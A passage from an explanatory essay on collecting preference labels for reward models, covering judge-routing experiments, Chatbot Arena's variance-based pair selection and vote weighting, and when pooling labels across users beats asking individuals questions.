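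| Selected pairs labelled by the judge | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| The same, plus the model's own labels | 41.2% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| The same, plus new problems written by the model | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

Selection accounted for about two of the nine points gained on GSM8K, most of the gain on WebInstruct, and none of the gain on MATH. The rest of the gains came from training on more data without collecting more labels from the judge.

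A theorem in the same paper can be used to value those extra labels. If a fraction ε of N labels are wrong at random, the N labels are worth about N × (1 − 2ε)² correct ones. In a sample checked by Singhal and colleagues, 76.4% of the labels from AERO's reward models agreed with the costly judge, so by this formula each would be worth about 0.28 of a costly label. But a model's errors are rarely random. If it always favours long responses, adding more of its labels will reinforce that bias instead of averaging it out.

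### Choosing which models to compare

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models. With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and the visitor doesn't choose which pair to compare.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a rule that favours pairs for which one more vote would do most to narrow the estimated win rate:

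chance of choosing a pair ∝ √(variance / n) − √(variance / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and the variance measures how uncertain its results are. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400. Pairs with higher variance are also chosen more often.

If every vote counted equally, the pairs the site chooses most often would have too much influence on the ranking. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide each vote's weight by the chance that the site would choose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance counts twice as much as a vote on a pair with a 2% chance. Reward-model teams can't easily make this correction when a rule always picks the highest-scoring queries, because every other query has no chance of being chosen.

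The researchers tested the rule by simulating votes from a model fitted to 213,576 real ones.

| Estimate | Votes needed with the rule | Votes needed with random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate for every pair, to a precision of 0.2 | 4,400 | 6,800 |
| Bradley-Terry score for every model, to a precision of 0.3 | 16,400 | 17,200 |

Random pairs needed 54% more votes for the win rates but only 5% more for the scores, which the ranking uses. A likely reason is that the Bradley-Terry model combines evidence from different pairs. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, those votes also provide evidence about A against C, so a lack of direct votes on that pair matters less.

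It is unclear whether Arena still uses this 2024 formula. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected more than 3 million votes and had become a separate project, LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) says that earlier, when the research organisation LMSYS ran the site, each model's chance of being chosen changed as models joined and left, so the choice was adaptive in some way.

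### What bulk collection gave up

The table below compares these systems with the analysts' interviews and with the large batches that most reward-model teams collect.

| | Whose preferences | What the answers are for | Cost of each question | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysts' interviews | One person's | A choice from a list | Explicit in some methods | When the remaining loss is small or another question isn't worth its cost |
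| Interviews by language models | One person's, often with help from other people's data | Usually predicting choices or writing responses for that person | Rarely calculated | Usually after a fixed time or number of questions |
| Routing to a costly judge | A single judge's in the experiments | Training a policy for general use | Not used to set the threshold | At the end of training |
| Chatbot Arena | The visitors' combined | Ranking a known set of models | Not in the formula | Never, as new models keep arriving |
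| Bulk reward modelling | Many labellers' combined | Training a policy for general use | Counted in the total budget | Usually when the budget runs out |

Bulk collection no longer ties each question to a decision. The analysts could skip a question when no answer would change their recommendation, but a reward-model team doesn't know which responses its policy will later have to choose between. The team also can't assume that all the answers fit one set of preferences. If two people disagree, the reward model treats the disagreement as a probability, and the team can't tell from that alone whether they want different things or one of them made a mistake. Finally, the team has no way to calculate when to stop because another label would be worth less than it costs.

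There is a good case that training a reward model for many users never required calculating the value of each question. An interview benefits only the person who answers it, so saving five questions for each of a million users saves five million answers. A reward model's labels serve everyone, so $85,000 of human comparisons costs less than nine cents per person for a million users. Halving the number of comparisons would save money, but users wouldn't notice.

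A general-purpose policy also has to handle requests that nobody has listed. A label that looks useless for one decision may help with another, and it can keep helping as the team trains new models. A team can also control its spending without a stopping rule for single questions. It can train on part of the data, measure how much the rest improves the result, and order fewer labels next time, as Ai2 did when it adjusted the size of its datasets.

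The results from CAPE also support pooling, since the average profile scored 72–82% with no questions to the user, and five questions added only four to six points. *CoAct* argues that stronger models might need careful selection even less, but its evidence is weak. On GSM8K, the best and worst selection methods ended 9 points apart with Llama-3-8B and only 1.3 points apart with the stronger Qwen3-4B, but Qwen had started at 88%, which left little room for improvement. On the other two sets of problems, the gap was larger with Qwen than with Llama.

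Pooling works less well when people want different things. In Li and colleagues' study, participants' answers to the test questions had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as a 77–23 split. Suppose a response is worth 1 to people who prefer it and 0 to everyone else. With that split, a policy that gives everybody the majority's choice is worth 0.77 on average, and more pooled labels would only make the estimate of the 77% more precise. One question that revealed which group a user belonged to would raise the value to 1, so it would be worth asking if the effort of answering reduced that value by less than 0.23.
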